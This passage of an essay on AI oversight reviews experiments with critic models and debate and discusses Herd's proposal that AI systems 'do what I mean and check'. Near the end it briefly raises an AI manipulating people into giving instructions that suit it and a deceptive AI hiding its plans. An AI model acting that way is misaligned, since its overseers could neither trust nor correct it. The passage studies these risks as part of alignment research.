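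Experiments at OpenAI support this for factual and technical errors. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model offered criticisms. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but less often when it worked with a person.

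In a *debate*, two advisers argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The advisers were experienced human debaters who could quote from the story. Judges got 84% of the questions right after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

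The researchers also compared human advisers with less skilled AI ones. Judges did better with the more skilled advisers when two of them debated, but worse when a single adviser argued alone. A user with one AI assistant is in the position of the judge with a single adviser.

Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which they already had opinions. People were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with a debate between two AI advisers than with a single adviser.

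Debate doesn't always help. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people one written argument for each of two answers to hard reading questions, and the arguments didn't improve people's accuracy. In the later studies where debate did help, debaters could answer each other, which may be what exposes a false claim, so the format probably matters as much as hearing two sides.

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the errors in the work or the correct answers, and they compared people's verdicts with these. A vague request has no answer known in advance, and this affects critics and debates differently.

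A critic could help a good deal with misreadings, because it only has to notice that the agent made a choice and say what would change, without knowing what the user wants. The owner can check and react to a statement like "This rule raises prices for 14 members who visit every week." But current models often fail to notice where a request is ambiguous, and a critic that listed every imaginable ambiguity would soon lose the owner's attention.

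Debate is harder to apply here because it relies on one side having to defend something false. "Regulars are the people who rent most" and "regulars are the people who joined longest ago" are both reasonable readings of the request, so neither debater has a lie to expose. One might win by being more persuasive, and the owner might leave with a preference they didn't have before.

Debaters could instead argue about the consequences of each definition, such as which customers will pay more and how much the shop will earn. These questions have true answers, and debate may help an owner who can't work them out. The owner would then choose between the definitions without advice on which to prefer. This approach wouldn't rely on the premise that people can follow the consequences of a reading unaided, but it wouldn't tell them what they want.

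Researchers could adapt the test of showing people the beach or the hills first by randomly choosing which definition the more skilled debater argues for. If people sided with the more skilled debater whichever definition that debater argued for, the debate gave them a preference instead of helping them apply one they already had.

### Checking before acting

The critic and the debaters are separate from the system that does the work. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, proposes building the check into that system's own goal. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as having its own goals and directing its own learning. He argues that developers should make its central goal to "do what I mean and check". It would try to follow instructions as the person meant them, and confirm its understanding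 before doing anything consequential.

Herd's model for how an AI should handle requests is a good employee. The first time the boss asks for a report, the employee confirms which report they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If they have to increase sales of one product, they don't do it by taking sales from another. Even if they are certain the boss wants a holiday, they ask before clearing the boss's calendar.

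A system that asked about everything would be unbearable, so it needs a rule for when to check. In the discussion of an earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, Herd suggests that it check when the likely consequences pass a threshold the person has set, or when it has conflicting ideas of what the person might mean.

The approach appeals to Herd because nobody has to write down human values precisely before switching the system on. People can decide what they want as they go, ask the system how it would interpret various commands, and tell it to stop. He believes language models already understand what people mean more than 90% of the time, and that this may be enough if the people in charge are diligent.

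The remaining 10% would still matter. Suppose the system misreads 100 of 1,000 instructions. The database assistants that Xu and colleagues tested flagged the choice in 38 to 70% of open requests, and the programmers rejected 49% of wrong assertions. If a system that relied on noticing competing meanings did about as well as those assistants, and its users checked as well as the programmers, people would catch 19 to 34 of the 100 misreadings. The figures come from quite different tasks, and a check that set out both meanings would probably do better. But people would still catch a misreading only if the system noticed the doubt and they resolved it correctly.

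The other trigger has a similar weakness, because a system that has misread an instruction may also misjudge the consequences of acting on it. An agent that takes "regulars" to mean the people who rent most will predict that its price rise affects no regulars, and will find nothing to check.

One objection to Herd's proposal is that understanding instructions is the easy part, and that making an AI system want to follow them is much harder. Herd accepts that this is hard, but replies that specifying the goal is another common point of failure, so a simpler goal is still progress. He adds that people can shut the system down if they notice a fault in time.

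Another objection is that a rough knowledge of what people usually mean won't be enough, because there is a great deal people don't know about the world, and an instruction may have no settled meaning in a situation the person giving it never imagined. Herd answers that the person decides what they intend and can clarify it in conversation. That works when they understand the situation well enough to have an intention about it. When they don't, the system has to explain the situation first, and its choice of what to mention can shape their answer.

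Herd himself raises some of the most serious problems. A system that took its goal to an extreme might manipulate people into giving instructions that suited it. If training had made it deceptive, it might not describe its plans honestly. Events could also move too fast to check with a person, so he thinks the proposal suits a gradual increase in AI abilities but might be hopeless in a sudden one.

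He also suggests that developers avoid using reinforcement learning to give the system its goal. That would remove one source of pressure towards misreadings that people approve, but later training the system on user ratings would bring the pressure back.

The good employee also keeps their work easy to change, which helps even when nobody spots a mistake in advance. When asked to set up a European division, they don't spend the whole budget before the boss has seen the plan, and they avoid steps that would make new instructions hard to follow. The pricing agent could likewise try its new rule for two weeks and keep the old prices on file. Then if the owner approves the wrong definition of a regular and hears about it from the retired members on Friday, they can change it back.
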